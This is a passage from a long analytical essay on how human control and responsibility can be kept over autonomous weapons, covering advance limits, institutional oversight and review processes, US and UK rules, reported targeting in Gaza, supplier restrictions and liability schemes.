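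Devitt also considers the objection that commanders, unlike patients, do not risk their own bodies. She replies that they risk legal responsibility and *moral injury*, the lasting distress of having taken part in something wrong. A more serious difference is that a patient decides what may happen to herself, while a commander decides what may happen to people who never agreed to it. A doctor or relative reading a care directive at the bedside can also see that the patient's situation is not the one she had in mind, but nobody can make that check when a weapon out of contact follows its directive.

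Soldiers can sometimes make up for a bad plan. Devitt mentions the battle of Goose Green in the Falklands War, where a detailed plan divided into phases nearly led to disaster for the British. She concludes that both commanders and autonomous systems must be able to adapt. But a commander who signs a directive giving the weapon more freedom to adapt decides less in advance. Devitt says that any weapon whose use is justified ought to have a directive, but she does not say which weapons would be acceptable.

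### What SIPRI and the Red Cross would add

The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) and the International Committee of the Red Cross accept that commanders should set limits beforehand but doubt that this is usually enough. Their joint report, *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020), recommends three kinds of control.

- **Limits on the weapon.** These cover the type of target, the area, the duration and the destructive effects. They also include fail-safes that make the weapon stop, return or destroy itself if it malfunctions or strays outside its boundaries.
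- **Control of the surroundings.** At sea, a force can declare an exclusion zone and keep civilian ships out of it. On land, it can put up barriers and warning signs. In the bulldozer calculation, such measures would lower the number of civilian vehicles instead of relying on an estimate.
- **Human supervision.** Someone watches the weapon and can intervene or deactivate it.

Boulanin and colleagues would combine these controls differently for each weapon and place. How much supervision they want depends largely on how quickly a lawful target can become unlawful. An incoming missile or a warship is military by nature, so a commander can often assume it will still be a lawful target when the weapon reaches it. A house is a lawful target only while enemy soldiers are using it. The law requires attackers to cancel or suspend an attack if they learn the target is no longer military, but a commander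 cannot do that without a link to the weapon.

People can gain legal protection faster than any other target, for example by surrendering. Boulanin and colleagues therefore expect that weapons that target people will always need a human supervisor or direct human control. They would allow unsupervised attacks on objects only in narrow cases where the other limits make the commander reasonably certain that the weapon will not endanger anyone the law protects. According to Anews, the Red Cross went further in November 2026 and urged states to ban unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that directly target people, and to restrict the rest.

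Wood replies that things can change even between the firing of a bullet and its impact. If control had to continue until impact, soldiers could not plant anti-tank mines or fire long-range artillery either. He grants that a longer delay or a greater distance calls for more precautions. This seems right, but some delays are too long for any precaution taken in advance to be enough. A watched field will probably stay empty for the minute a shell may be in the air, but a weapon that searches for ten hours will meet vehicles that had not set out when the commander approved the mission.

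Tight limits on time and area can make an autonomous weapon more like the shell. If an observer has just seen enemy tanks in an empty field and the weapon has ten minutes to find them, the scene has little time to change. The commander must also launch the same weapon that the testers examined, so Wood excludes weapons that keep learning during a mission.

### The price of tight limits

Limits reduce the gains from autonomy more for some weapons than for others. A ship's defences against missiles lose almost nothing, because they need to be fast and only have to cover the space around the ship. The weapon limited to searching a field for ten minutes still resists jamming. But a weapon meant to hunt for tanks across a province for several days cannot do its job under tight limits on time and area.

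In the bulldozer example, reducing the area from 40 square kilometres to four prevents nine-tenths of the wrongful attacks. If the enemy's tanks are spread evenly, it also spares nine-tenths of them. Limiting attacks to the night works much better, because the farmers are gone but the tanks are still there. The commander needs to know a good deal about the place to find such a limit. If she already knows where the tanks are and that no civilians are nearby, people or other machines have done much of the searching that she wanted the weapon to do.

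Stricter targeting parameters have a drawback too, because the weapon will recognise fewer real targets. Suppose each of four sensors recognises a real tank nine times out of ten, and their failures are independent. If all four must agree, the weapon will recognise only 0.9⁴, or about 66 percent, of the tanks it meets. The commander might reasonably accept this to protect farmers, but she will need to send more weapons to destroy the same number of tanks.

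Supervision can mean giving up even more. Boulanin and colleagues cite a formula by Robin Murphy and Jennifer Burke for the number of people needed to run robots safely: one for each vehicle, one for each payload and one safety officer. Ten drones with one payload each would need 21 people. If that ratio is right, an army that adds full supervision to the other limits gives up the hope of having one person direct many drones.

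### Who checks the limits?

Wood assumes that states and soldiers act in good faith and at least try to obey the law. He thinks this assumption is unavoidable, because people acting in bad faith would ignore any rule. But many people fall between perfect good faith and contempt for the law. An officer who badly wants a mission to go ahead may persuade herself that the area contains fewer bulldozers than it does. She is not acting in bad faith, and she would probably estimate more carefully if she knew someone would check.

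Outsiders would find these limits hard to check. An inspector can measure a warhead or calculate a drone's range from its fuel tank, but the permitted area, the hour of attack and the confidence threshold are settings that soldiers can change before the next flight. A journalist who later finds a burnt-out bulldozer will not be able to tell from the wreck whether the commander set careless limits, the software failed to obey strict ones or the driver was unlucky.

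Anyone allowed to read an advance control directive and the weapon's records could answer that question. Australia, Devitt's case study, already requires its forces to keep an auditable record of their decisions. But an army has military reasons to keep such documents secret, since an enemy could learn from them where the army's weapons may not attack. The army may also want to hide its mistakes. Other states and the families of the dead would then have to take the army's word for what its limits were.

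## Moving control to organisations and oversight institutions

A commander will probably set more careful limits if other people have to approve them and can check later whether she kept to them. Under *institutional oversight*, an organisation controls its weapons through roles, reviews, approvals and audits, even if no single person directs an attack. Its supporters also reject premise 3 of the dilemma. They argue that armed forces divided control among many people long before they had autonomous weapons, so a weapon without an operator may change less than it seems to.

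According to an article from the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law, even Moyes's original arguments for meaningful human control did not require physical control over a weapon. On this view, human control consists of all the structures people create to manage war, and a weapon that does not fit within them is unacceptable.

### One compound, many decisions

Ekelhof (2019), in *Moving Beyond Semantics on Autonomous Weapons*, complains that nobody knows what "meaningful human control" means in practice. For her research, she spoke with more than 50 people who work in targeting and attended military exercises and war games. In a related ICRC blog post, *Autonomous weapons* (2018), she follows an F-16 sent to bomb a military compound on a cloudy night with heavy rain. Its bombs steer themselves to a set of coordinates by satellite.

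| Stage | Who decides | What they decide |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | Commander, intelligence staff and legal advisers | Whether the compound is a lawful target, how much civilian harm to expect, and which weapons and aim points to use |
| Briefing | The pilot's superiors | What the pilot needs to know |
| Find, fix and track | Mostly settled in planning | The pilot flies to the coordinates without confirming the target by eye |
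| Target | Tactical command | Whether the pilot may attack without asking again |
| Engage | Pilot, prompted by a computer | When to release the bomb, which then guides itself |
| Assess | Pilot, then others with better information | Whether the bomb hit the compound and what damage it did |

The pilot does not gather intelligence about the compound or analyse whether bombing it is lawful, and she probably never sees it. But few people would say the attack was out of human control, since a commander and his staff had examined the target beforehand. Ekelhof therefore thinks it may be a mistake to ask whether the pilot has meaningful control, and better to ask how the organisation secures control over the important decisions. Different people make those decisions at different times, an arrangement she calls *distributed control*.

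The division of work changes when a target turns up unexpectedly. In some cases the pilot receives only the information she needs to attack effectively, and may not even know what kind of target it is. In others she may have to do much more to make sure the attack is lawful.

Ekelhof's example undermines the idea that an autonomous weapon takes over decisions an operator used to make alone, but it does not show that removing people is harmless. A satellite-guided bomb does part of the pilot's work. A weapon that searches for tanks also does the work of the staff who would have found and approved each target, and whose judgement made up for what the pilot did not know. Distributed control therefore supports Cummings's view that a missile can replace the pilot when the target is fixed, but it is a weaker reason to trust a weapon that finds its own targets.

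### Checks before, during and after an attack

Verdiesen (2024) and her colleagues have designed a framework for what they call comprehensive human oversight. They define accountability as an obligation to explain one's actions to a *forum*, such as a court or a parliament. Their framework has a technical layer (the machine), a socio-technical layer (the people who work with it) and a governance layer (the institutions that supervise both). For a drone that hunts tanks, the controls might look like this:

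| | Before use | During use | After use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical | Engineers test the drone in realistic conditions | Software keeps it inside the permitted area | Its records show what it detected and attacked |
| Socio-technical | The commander trains her staff and sets limits | Staff follow the drone and can recall it | The unit reviews the attack |
| Governance | Lawyers and senior officials approve the weapon | An independent body watches for repeated mistakes | Legislators or courts demand an explanation |

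Oversight is hardest while the drone is deployed, because the staff may have no link to it or no time to respond. Verdiesen considers governance the most important layer of oversight, since accountability depends on institutions strong enough to demand explanations and check behaviour.

She also uses a *glass box* method, which lets people check a machine without understanding how it works inside. They translate a value into rules about observable behaviour, then check whether the machine follows them. For example, "protect children" might become "do not attack within 300 metres of a school", which an inspector could check by comparing a drone's records with a map. Like other physical stand-ins for moral properties, such a rule can fail to protect the value behind it, since a drone could obey it and still attack a school bus.

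An essay from the Hoover Institution also recommends looking at a weapon's whole life. People have the most control over it during political decisions and early research, and the least while it is in use. The essay suggests learning from air-crash investigators, who determine whether the user or the technology failed, then search the records for whoever trained the user badly or built the faulty part. This is a good model for training accidents, but in a war the wreckage may be in enemy territory, and the army under investigation usually holds the records.

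More checks help only if they can fail independently. Suppose, with invented figures, that 50 of 1,000 proposed targets are wrong and that three reviewers each catch 80% of the mistakes. If the reviewers work independently, together they will miss an average of 50 × 0.2³ = 0.4 mistakes. But if 20 of the mistakes come from an out-of-date map that all three reviewers use, about 20 wrong targets will get through, and a fourth reviewer with the same map would not help. The review that failed to prevent the bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade may have had this problem.

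### Jobs that create joint responsibility

Every review also needs someone whose job is to get the answer right. Miller thinks armed forces can close responsibility gaps by designing such jobs carefully. In his example, a soldier reports a man who seems to be burying a bomb. Analysts study close-up pictures from a drone and correctly conclude that he is burying one. The commander then gives the order, and the operator fires.

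Miller calls this a *joint action*. The analysts would not report their conclusion unless they expected someone to act on it, and the operator would not fire without it. They share the aim of killing the man if and only if they know that he is laying a bomb. Each is therefore responsible for her own part and, jointly with the others, for his death. An army can also give people new duties. Someone who accepts a job as an analyst accepts a duty to reach her own conclusion, and she fails in that duty if she merely repeats what the software suggests.

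Miller would extend this arrangement to some weapons that attack by themselves, as long as a person can override them. He distinguishes three cases:

- The staff have enough time and information to judge whether to override each attack.
- So many attackers arrive together that nobody can judge them one by one, but the staff can stop the whole defence when it starts or at any time afterwards. They don't have to make a separate judgement about each attacker.
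- A single attacker approaches, and shooting it down would probably kill some civilians nearby, while letting it through would kill a great many. Someone could physically press the override but has no time to make an informed decision.

Miller regards the last two cases as moral dilemmas and thinks that using the weapon could sometimes be justified. The commanders who decided to deploy it would be jointly responsible for the result.

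The single-attacker case makes it harder to defend Miller's ban on weapons that nobody can override. If nobody has time to use the override sensibly, the commanders' responsibility comes from their decision to deploy the weapon, which they would also make for a weapon without an override. A better reason to require an override is that it lets someone shut down a malfunctioning weapon, even if she cannot judge its individual targets. Miller finds it hard to see why anyone would design a weapon without this protection. But jamming can remove it from a weapon designed with it, as happens to Ukrainian drones in their last seconds of flight.

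Joint responsibility also becomes less convincing as the group grows. The analysts and the operator know they are taking part in an attack. A clerk who enters an address in an intelligence database may never hear about the attack that relies on it a year later. If she mistypes it, the attack could kill the wrong family, but she does not share the aim that makes Miller's example a joint action.

### Evidence before approval

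The legal and policy scholar Ben Green thinks institutions should also have to prove that their human supervisors can oversee the software effectively. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he reviewed 41 policies on software that helps officials make decisions, such as whether to detain someone before trial. Some forbid decisions made by software alone, while others require officials to have discretion to overrule it or require their involvement to be "meaningful".

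Green found that people generally cannot provide the oversight these policies expect of them, which fits the evidence on operators who supervise machines. He also thinks the policies do harm. They make it easier to adopt faulty software because everyone assumes an official will catch its mistakes, and they let agencies and suppliers avoid blame when the official does not.

He proposes institutional oversight in two stages. First, an agency must show that using software for the decision is appropriate at all, and support any plan for human supervision with empirical evidence. Then the public must be able to review the agency's case, and the agency may not adopt the software without democratic approval.

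Green wrote about civilian government, but the first stage would suit weapons well. An army that relied on operators to stop mistaken attacks would have to test real operators at a realistic pace and report how many mistakes they caught. If they caught hardly any, the army could not count them as a safeguard. The second stage is harder to apply, because an enemy would also read whatever the army published. Legislators with security clearance could review the evidence instead, although voters would then have to trust those legislators.

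### Legal reviews of new weapons

International law already requires one kind of institutional check. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions obliges states to determine whether international law would prohibit a new weapon in some or all circumstances. More than 170 states have joined the protocol, but in the late 2010s experts commonly estimated that fewer than 20 states were known to review new weapons systematically. The United States does so, although it has not ratified the protocol.

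The true number may be higher, since states do not have to publish their reviews. The lack of such a requirement is also the system's main weakness. The government that wants the weapon chooses the reviewers and decides whether anyone else may see their conclusion, so outsiders may be unable to tell a dishonest or careless review from a good one.

Autonomous weapons are also harder to review for lawfulness. A tank-hunting weapon may mistake bulldozers for tanks. Whether it can be used lawfully therefore depends on how many bulldozers are nearby, so reviewers would need to approve it for some places and not others. Their conclusion may stop being valid when engineers update the software.

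### The American approval process

The United States requires a further review for some autonomous weapons under the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, the second version of Directive 3000.09, which took effect in January 2023. Before formal development of such a weapon begins, three senior officials must approve it: the Under Secretary for Policy, the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering. Before the armed forces can field it, the Under Secretary for Policy and the Vice Chairman must approve it again, along with the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment.

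The reviewers check, among other things, that the weapon meets the directive's standard of "appropriate" human judgement. The department says that the appropriate level varies with the weapon and the situation, and that human judgement does not require manual control. The directive therefore places few fixed limits on what the reviewers may approve. Its value depends on whether they ask hard questions and on the test results they receive. If a weapon's software changes, for example because the weapon learns, testers must examine it again.

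The Deputy Secretary can still waive the senior review for an urgent military need. Congress requires the department to notify it of each waiver and to report annually, through 2029, on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. These outside checks keep legislators informed but don't give them a veto.

In June 2026 President Trump signed a national security memorandum ordering the department to rewrite the directive within 90 days and review it every year, as Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* explains. In a letter a week later, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) asked how the department would protect American and allied forces if the new rules sped up fielding, shortened testing or reduced commanders' ability to exercise judgement. Michael Horowitz, who helped write the earlier policy, was less worried,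 telling Breaking Defense that the memorandum contained more continuity than change and that the department had already announced an update. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* gave the deadline as early September, but it is unclear whether the department met it.

Other American rules have been changing in favour of speed. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* describes instructions that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed in September 2026 for weapons that shoot down drones. Under these instructions, lawyers should finish reviewing a weapon within ten days of receiving the information they need. Commanders should weigh the danger of delay alongside the danger of using the weapon, and an official who rejects a request must sign an explanation.

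There is a reasonable case for this. *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) describes the department's approval processes as historically lengthy, and soldiers can die while they wait for a defence against drones. The instructions also leave the rules for using these weapons unchanged. But requiring officials to justify rejections makes it easier to approve a request than to reject it, unless approvals require an equally careful explanation. The pressure to approve is unlikely to ease soon. The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates 'Autowarcom' to expand AI and drone capabilities* reports that when Hegseth announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command two days later, he complained that "the pace of war is changing faster than the process to support it".

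### Approving targets in Gaza

Directive 3000.09 applies only to weapons, so it seems to leave out software that just recommends targets. This omission matters because such software was reportedly used in the war in Gaza.

In April 2024 the magazine +972 reported, citing six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, that a system called Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to check that the target was a man, although the army knew that the system was wrong in roughly one case in ten. Officers said that early in the war the army accepted 15 or 20 civilian deaths in an attack on a junior militant, and sometimes more than 100 for a senior commander. In December 2024 the New York Times reported that an order issued on the first day of the war had allowed mid-ranking officers to risk killing up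 to 20 civilians in each strike.

The Israeli army disputes much of this. It described Lavender as a database for comparing intelligence and denied using AI to identify militants. It also said that analysts examined targets independently and that officers assessed the expected civilian harm of each strike. It told the Times that its rules had changed after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023 but that its forces had continued to follow the law.

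If the officers' account is accurate, the reviews were too short to catch most errors, and a shortage of staff does not fully explain why they were so short. Reviewing 37,000 names for 20 seconds each would take about 206 hours. At 20 minutes each, it would take about 12,300 hours, which 60 reviewers working 40 hours a week could finish in just over five weeks. A large army could probably have found 60 reviewers, although some names would have required new intelligence, which takes longer to collect.

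Longer reviews would not have prevented deaths that the rules allowed. An officer who correctly identified a junior militant, counted 15 civilians around him and approved the attack would have been following the procedure the officers described. Only someone able to challenge the rule could have prevented those deaths. People outside the army learned about the rule mainly because officers spoke to journalists.

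### Suppliers that refuse some uses

Companies that supply an army's software are outside its chain of command and can write restrictions into their contracts. In February 2026 this led to a public dispute between the US defence department and Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models. Anthropic refused to let the department use its models in fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The department wanted permission to use them for any lawful purpose, and blacklisted the company. By October a US appeals court had upheld the blacklisting, according to a headline that accompanied C4ISRNET's *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (2026).

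The June memorandum made such restrictions riskier for other suppliers. Nguyen and Horowitz, in *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*, report that the memorandum requires agencies to end contracts with AI companies that repeatedly limit how the government uses their technology. It also makes the military chain of command, rather than outside regulators, accountable for the use of AI. The Next Web's *Trump signs memo putting ‘most advanced AI’ into military hands* adds that the memorandum bans suppliers from "pulling the plug".

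That ban is easier to defend than the rule about contracts. A company that switches off software during a battle could get soldiers killed, and it may know nothing about what they are doing. A restriction agreed before the sale avoids this danger because the army can plan around it or buy from someone else.

Contract terms are a weak form of control because an army can buy elsewhere. They may delay an army, but they will stop it only if every capable supplier insists on the same terms or the product is very hard to replace. A supplier may also be unable to see how the army uses its software in secret operations. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, points out that people disagree on what "autonomous weapons" means, so a company and an army could sign the same clause with different weapons in mind.

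Legislators have a better claim than these companies to set a country's rules on killing, because they are elected. In the summer of 2026 a U.S. Senate panel approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). A law would bind every supplier and would still apply when the army changed contractors.

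### When everyone has signed

Legislators and courts can correct a military policy only if they know about it. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, reveals that the US military revised its targeting doctrine in April 2026 without announcing it. The doctrine describes a move from systems in which a person initiates actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human was always in the loop for critical decisions. The two statements may be compatible, since the doctrine was describing the future. Outsiders could not easily check, because the newest version available to the public dates from 2018, although the doctrine is not classified.

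Even with full access, an investigator may struggle to find someone to hold responsible. Suppose an autonomous weapon destroys an ambulance. The engineer says the weapon passed its tests, the reviewers say they approved it only for open country, the planner says her map showed open country, and the commander says everyone had signed off. All of them may be telling the truth. Miller can reply that joint responsibility does not shrink as more people share it, and that each of them should answer for the attack. But to punish any of them, a court must still establish what that person knew and did. Liability schemes try to avoid this problem by deciding in advance who will pay.

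A simpler remedy is to name one person who answers for each important decision. Hegseth's counter-drone instructions do this for delays by giving every approval hurdle a responsible owner, a deadline and a way to refer disputes upwards. An army could do the same for mistakes by naming the person responsible for suspending a weapon after a wrongful attack and requiring that person to explain any decision to keep using it.

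Such a person would also reduce the harm done while a fault is being corrected. Suppose a force flies 40 missions a day with a weapon that makes one wrongful attack in every 100 missions. If investigators need 30 days to find the fault and change the rules, the weapon will make about 12 more wrongful attacks in the meantime. An official who could ground it after the second wrongful attack would prevent most of them. But she would also deprive the force of the weapon for weeks, perhaps because of two unrelated accidents, and her superiors might press her to wait for more evidence.

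### Control over a policy instead of an attack

Institutions are well placed to notice that a weapon keeps confusing ambulances with army lorries, or that a limit on civilian deaths is too high. No operator sees enough attacks to recognise such a pattern. By changing the rules, an institution can then protect people in thousands of later attacks, more than even the most attentive operator could.

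With this approach, people give up control over individual attacks. Suppose that while the F-16 in Ekelhof's example is in the air, an intelligence officer learns that the enemy has moved captured soldiers into the compound. The commander can radio the pilot and call off the attack. If the air force had replaced the pilot with a weapon that nobody can contact, the commander could not stop the attack, even though he knew about the prisoners.

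## Assigning responsibility without control

Even when nobody can call off an attack, people can decide beforehand who will be responsible for it. Proponents of this approach accept that autonomy removes human control over the outcome. They question only one of the reasons for premise 4 of the dilemma, the claim that nobody can fairly be held responsible for a machine they did not control.

### Signing for whatever the machine does

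Sparrow objects that officers would sometimes be punished for "actions over which they had no control" (quoted by the philosopher John Danaher in *How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap*, 2017). Champagne and Tonkens reply in *Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare* (2013) that this is unfair only if other people assign the responsibility to the officer, and that it is fair if she accepts it freely and in advance, knowing that the weapon may do something terrible.

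Champagne and Tonkens describe an arrangement they call *blank check* responsibility. Before the army deploys a weapon that chooses its own targets, a general or a president publicly agrees to take the blame, and any punishment, for whatever it does. She also gets the praise if it behaves well. Champagne and Tonkens would make this agreement a condition of holding high office, so that the prestige of the post comes with this liability. Anyone who forces her to sign becomes responsible instead. If nobody is willing to sign, the army should not deploy the weapon. Champagne and Tonkens do not endorse such weapons, and they suggest asking serving officers whether they would sign, since the answers might be enough to stop development.

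Their model is a ship's captain, who takes the blame for her officers' misconduct even if nothing she did led to it. They admit that the proposal works like scapegoating, because people create the link between the culprit and the act by deciding that it exists. But the general volunteers for the role, unlike a scapegoat, who has no choice.

The main benefit is caution before launch, because a general who might go to prison has a strong reason to demand good tests. A cynic could object that after one general is punished, another will sign and the killing will resume. Champagne and Tonkens answer that volunteers should become harder to find after each disaster. That seems plausible if those who sign are actually punished, which is less certain for a president than for a lieutenant.

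### Can anyone volunteer to be guilty?

Suppose two generals accept responsibility for identical weapons after equally careful tests. One weapon operates within the law throughout the war. The other bombs surrendering soldiers because of a fault that no reasonable test would have revealed. Only the second general goes to prison, although both made the same decision on the same evidence.

Luck affects punishment elsewhere too. A drunk driver who kills someone usually gets a longer sentence than one who gets home safely, though both did wrong by driving drunk. But if the generals took every reasonable precaution, it is hard to say what the second general did wrong.

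The general's consent does not solve this problem. If a mother offered to serve her son's prison sentence, a court would refuse because she did not commit the crime, though few people would object if she paid his fine. Agreement can transfer a debt to someone else, but not guilt. The general's signature can make it fair to demand her resignation or a public explanation, since these burdens come with an office, but it cannot make her deserve punishment as a war criminal.

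Champagne and Tonkens expect the objection that a person can be responsible for a harm only if she helped cause it, and they suggest dropping this requirement for automated warfare. They hardly need to, because the general ordered the deployment, and *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* counts giving an order as causal involvement. However, she may not be at fault. She deserves blame for a reckless deployment whether or not she signed anything, but if she was careful, her signature exposes her to punishment she does not deserve.

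### A tolerated rate of failure

Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, would blame people only for their own failures. They start from the way we assign blame when a bridge collapses. A driver who takes a seven-ton lorry over a bridge marked for five tons is to blame. If the builder put too much sand in the concrete, the blame falls on the builder and probably the inspector as well. But nobody is to blame if a once-in-300-years flood destroys a well-built bridge, because the money needed to make it strong enough could have done more good elsewhere.

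Simpson and Müller call the reliability that a system ought to have its *tolerance level*. For a weapon, it includes how often the weapon may attack someone it should not. They mention one civilian for every 100 combatants as a possible figure. Blame then depends on who fell short:

| What went wrong | Who is to blame |
|---|---|
| The state set no standard for the weapon | Public authorities |
| Poor design or manufacture made the weapon less reliable than the standard requires | Engineers |
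| The commander used the weapon in conditions it was not approved for | The commander |
| Everyone met the standard, and the weapon still killed a civilian | Nobody |

Simpson and Müller use Sparrow's own comparison with child soldiers to argue against him. Joseph Kony's Lord's Resistance Army abducted and armed children in central Africa, and nobody doubts that Kony is responsible for the killings they committed. Anyone who gives a weapon to someone unfit to use it is at least negligent. Simpson adds in the Blavatnik School of Government's *Ethics New Military Technologies* that legal regulation can create moral responsibilities, so courts are not limited to choosing among the programmer, the commander and the machine.

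The last row of the table is a large concession, because it means no one is to blame for some deaths. Simpson and Müller defend it by comparing weapons with medicines. Suppose the malaria drug mefloquine may cause hallucinations in no more than one patient in 1,000. If a patient hallucinates, the company may owe him compensation, but it did nothing wrong by selling a drug that does more good than harm.

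One wrongful attack can't show whether a weapon meets its reliability standard, just as one patient's reaction can't show whether a drug meets its standard. If the standard allows one wrongful attack in every 100, a weapon that exactly meets it still has about an 8 percent chance of making three or more in its first 100 attacks. A weapon with twice that error rate has about a 40 percent chance of making no more than one. Investigators would need records of many more attacks before they could fairly accuse the engineers, and those records may not apply to the next campaign. *Reliability Standards for Autonomous Weapons* points out that even a rifle has no single level of reliability, because it jams more often in a sandy desert than in a temperate forest.

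### Who bears the risk

Even a low failure rate can be unfair, because the civilians who bear the risk never agreed to it. Simpson and Müller therefore require that the weapon put civilians at less risk than an army of human soldiers would, and that the risk be as low as technology allows.

Even then, an army that sends robots removes the danger to its own soldiers, while foreign civilians still face some. To show that this inequality can be acceptable, Simpson and Müller adapt an example by the philosopher James Lenman. In their version, twenty million people each face a 1 in 500,000 risk of death, and a government can choose between two policies.

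| Policy | Risk to the better-off group | Risk to the worse-off group | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 1 in 500,000 | 1 in 500,000 | 40 |
| Protect most people by endangering a few | 1 in 19 million, for 19 million people | 1 in 100,000, for 1 million people | 11 |
| Protect everyone, but unequally | None, for 10 million people | 1 in 1 million, for 10 million people | 10 |

If the government protects most people by exposing a million others to five times their original risk, those million can reasonably complain. Nobody is worse off if it instead protects everyone, even if some people gain more than others. Simpson and Müller think using robots could be like this second policy, removing all of the risk to soldiers and some of the risk to civilians.

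But the comparison has to cover the whole war. Suppose soldiers make two wrongful attacks in every 100, and robots make one. If robots are so cheap that the army carries out 400 attacks instead of 100, the expected number of wrongful attacks rises from two to four. Civilians are then in more danger even though each attack is less likely to be wrongful, so the robots would fail Simpson and Müller's test. They call it a "deep and difficult question" whether robots would pass. They are most hopeful about places where civilians rarely go, such as underwater.

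### Who answers for a self-driving car in Britain

*Strict liability* makes someone pay for a harm even without being at fault. British law on self-driving cars uses it to compensate victims and has separate rules about blame. Under the *Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018*, the insurer pays when an insured car causes an accident while driving itself. The victim does not have to find out whether the camera, the software or the owner caused the accident. The insurer can then recover the money from anyone else who is liable.

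The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* concentrates on safety and blame. It requires the government to write safety principles aimed at making authorised vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". This standard tolerates some failures, since careful drivers also have accidents. Each authorised vehicle must have an *authorised self-driving entity*, which is responsible for how the vehicle drives. Shoosmiths' *Automated Vehicles Act spotlight on liability* gives the manufacturer as an example.

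The *user-in-charge* is a person in the car who could take the controls. PACTS's *Welcoming the Automated Vehicles Act* (2024) explains that she must keep the car roadworthy and take over when it prompts her to, but is not responsible for how it drives itself. On journeys without a user-in-charge, a licensed operator must detect and respond to problems.

Suppose a car drives itself along an approved motorway while its user-in-charge reads a book. It hits a broken-down van and kills the van's driver. His family can claim from the insurer, and investigators then look for the cause.

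| What investigators find | Who else answers |
|---|---|
| The software missed the van, and the company had told regulators everything it knew | The company, since regulators can order changes or, on certain grounds, withdraw the car's authorisation. The user has committed no driving offence. |
| The car asked the user to take over, and she was still reading when the time ran out | The user, who can now face prosecution as a driver. She keeps her protection if the crash happened because the car broke the rules for handling such a failure safely. |
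| The company had hidden tests in which its cars missed stationary vehicles | The company, and perhaps individual managers. The most serious offence carries up to 14 years in prison. |
| The owner had skipped an update that she knew was critical to safety | The owner, from whom the insurer can recover money if the policy allows it |

The Act makes it harder to use the person in the car as a moral crumple zone. In *Moral responsibility for unforeseen harms caused by autonomous systems*, Porter (2021) imagines a passenger, Jacinta, whose car is slow to detect a child because trees cast striped shadows across the road. The car prompts her to take over but leaves her too little time, and it injures the child. The British rules would probably protect her, because they are meant to require a warning long enough to act on. They would not have protected the safety driver in Tempe, because a car that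 someone has to monitor does not count as driving itself.

The Act also contains a fairer version of the blank check. Regulators may require a company to name a person who consents to be responsible for the information it gives them. Like Champagne and Tonkens's general, she accepts responsibility in advance. If the company lies about safety, she commits the offence too, unless she can prove that she took all reasonable precautions.

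The insurance rule has been in force since April 2021, but much of the newer scheme is untested. An August 2024 copy of the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* marks the user's protection as not yet in force. Carrilho reported on the website Net Zero Compare in September 2026 that the government was aiming for full implementation in 2027.

### Paying for a death and answering for it

When a family claims for a death, the 2018 Act treats the harm as if the insurer's own "wrongful act, neglect or default" had caused it, although the insurer did nothing wrong. The insurer's payment may be what the family most needs, but they can receive it without learning why the car failed to detect the van and without anyone admitting a mistake.

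The 2024 Act has separate rules for obtaining explanations. Regulators can demand documents from the company and interview its employees, and lying to regulators is a crime. Prosecutors generally cannot use an employee's answers against her, except in cases about false or withheld information and similar offences. This protection makes punishment less likely but improves the chance of learning what happened. Even if the company was not to blame, it answers for the death in one sense when it explains the crash and corrects the fault, but not when it only pays compensation.

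### Would liability work in war?

War-crimes law mostly punishes people who intended to attack civilians or knew they were doing so, so many honest mistakes leave no one criminally liable. *Countering the "Humans vs. AWS" Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (2025) argues that the law's main principles need rethinking to avoid such gaps and to avoid blaming the wrong people. States already owe compensation when they violate the law of armed conflict, but a mistaken attack may not be a violation if the attacker took every feasible precaution.

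Strict liability could cover these cases, because a state would pay for any mistaken attack on civilians by its weapon, whether or not anyone was careless. The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof has proposed a related scheme of "war torts", in which states would be liable for serious violations by their autonomous weapons even if no individual was guilty. States have accepted strict liability before, in a 1972 treaty that makes them pay for damage their satellites and rockets cause on the ground.

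War would still make such a scheme harder to run than car insurance, because the law of armed conflict permits attacks that kill some civilians, while no driver has a right to crash into a van. Either the state pays for all civilian deaths, including those from lawful attacks, or someone has to investigate which deaths were mistakes, which strict liability was meant to avoid. The army usually holds the evidence, and courts often refuse to hear claims about a state's conduct in battle.

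The payments might also be too small to change what armies do. Suppose a state pays $50,000 for each wrongful death, and its weapon causes one such death every 100 missions. The expected cost is $500 a mission, which may be far less than the price of the weapon. A car manufacturer whose vehicles keep crashing will also lose customers, but the civilians an army endangers are not its customers. Unless someone can ground the weapon, as British regulators can suspend a car's authorisation, the army could keep using it and pay for the wrongful deaths.

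### Is there a gap at all?

Some philosophers think these schemes solve a problem that does not exist. Michael Robillard argues that Sparrow's idea of an autonomous weapon is incoherent. If the weapon really makes decisions, it is responsible for them, and if it does not, the decisions belong to the people who built and used it. The first half of this argument does not follow, because a ten-year-old makes real decisions without being fully responsible for them. The second half seems right about present weapons, but it establishes only whose decisions to examine, and all of those decisions may have been reasonable.

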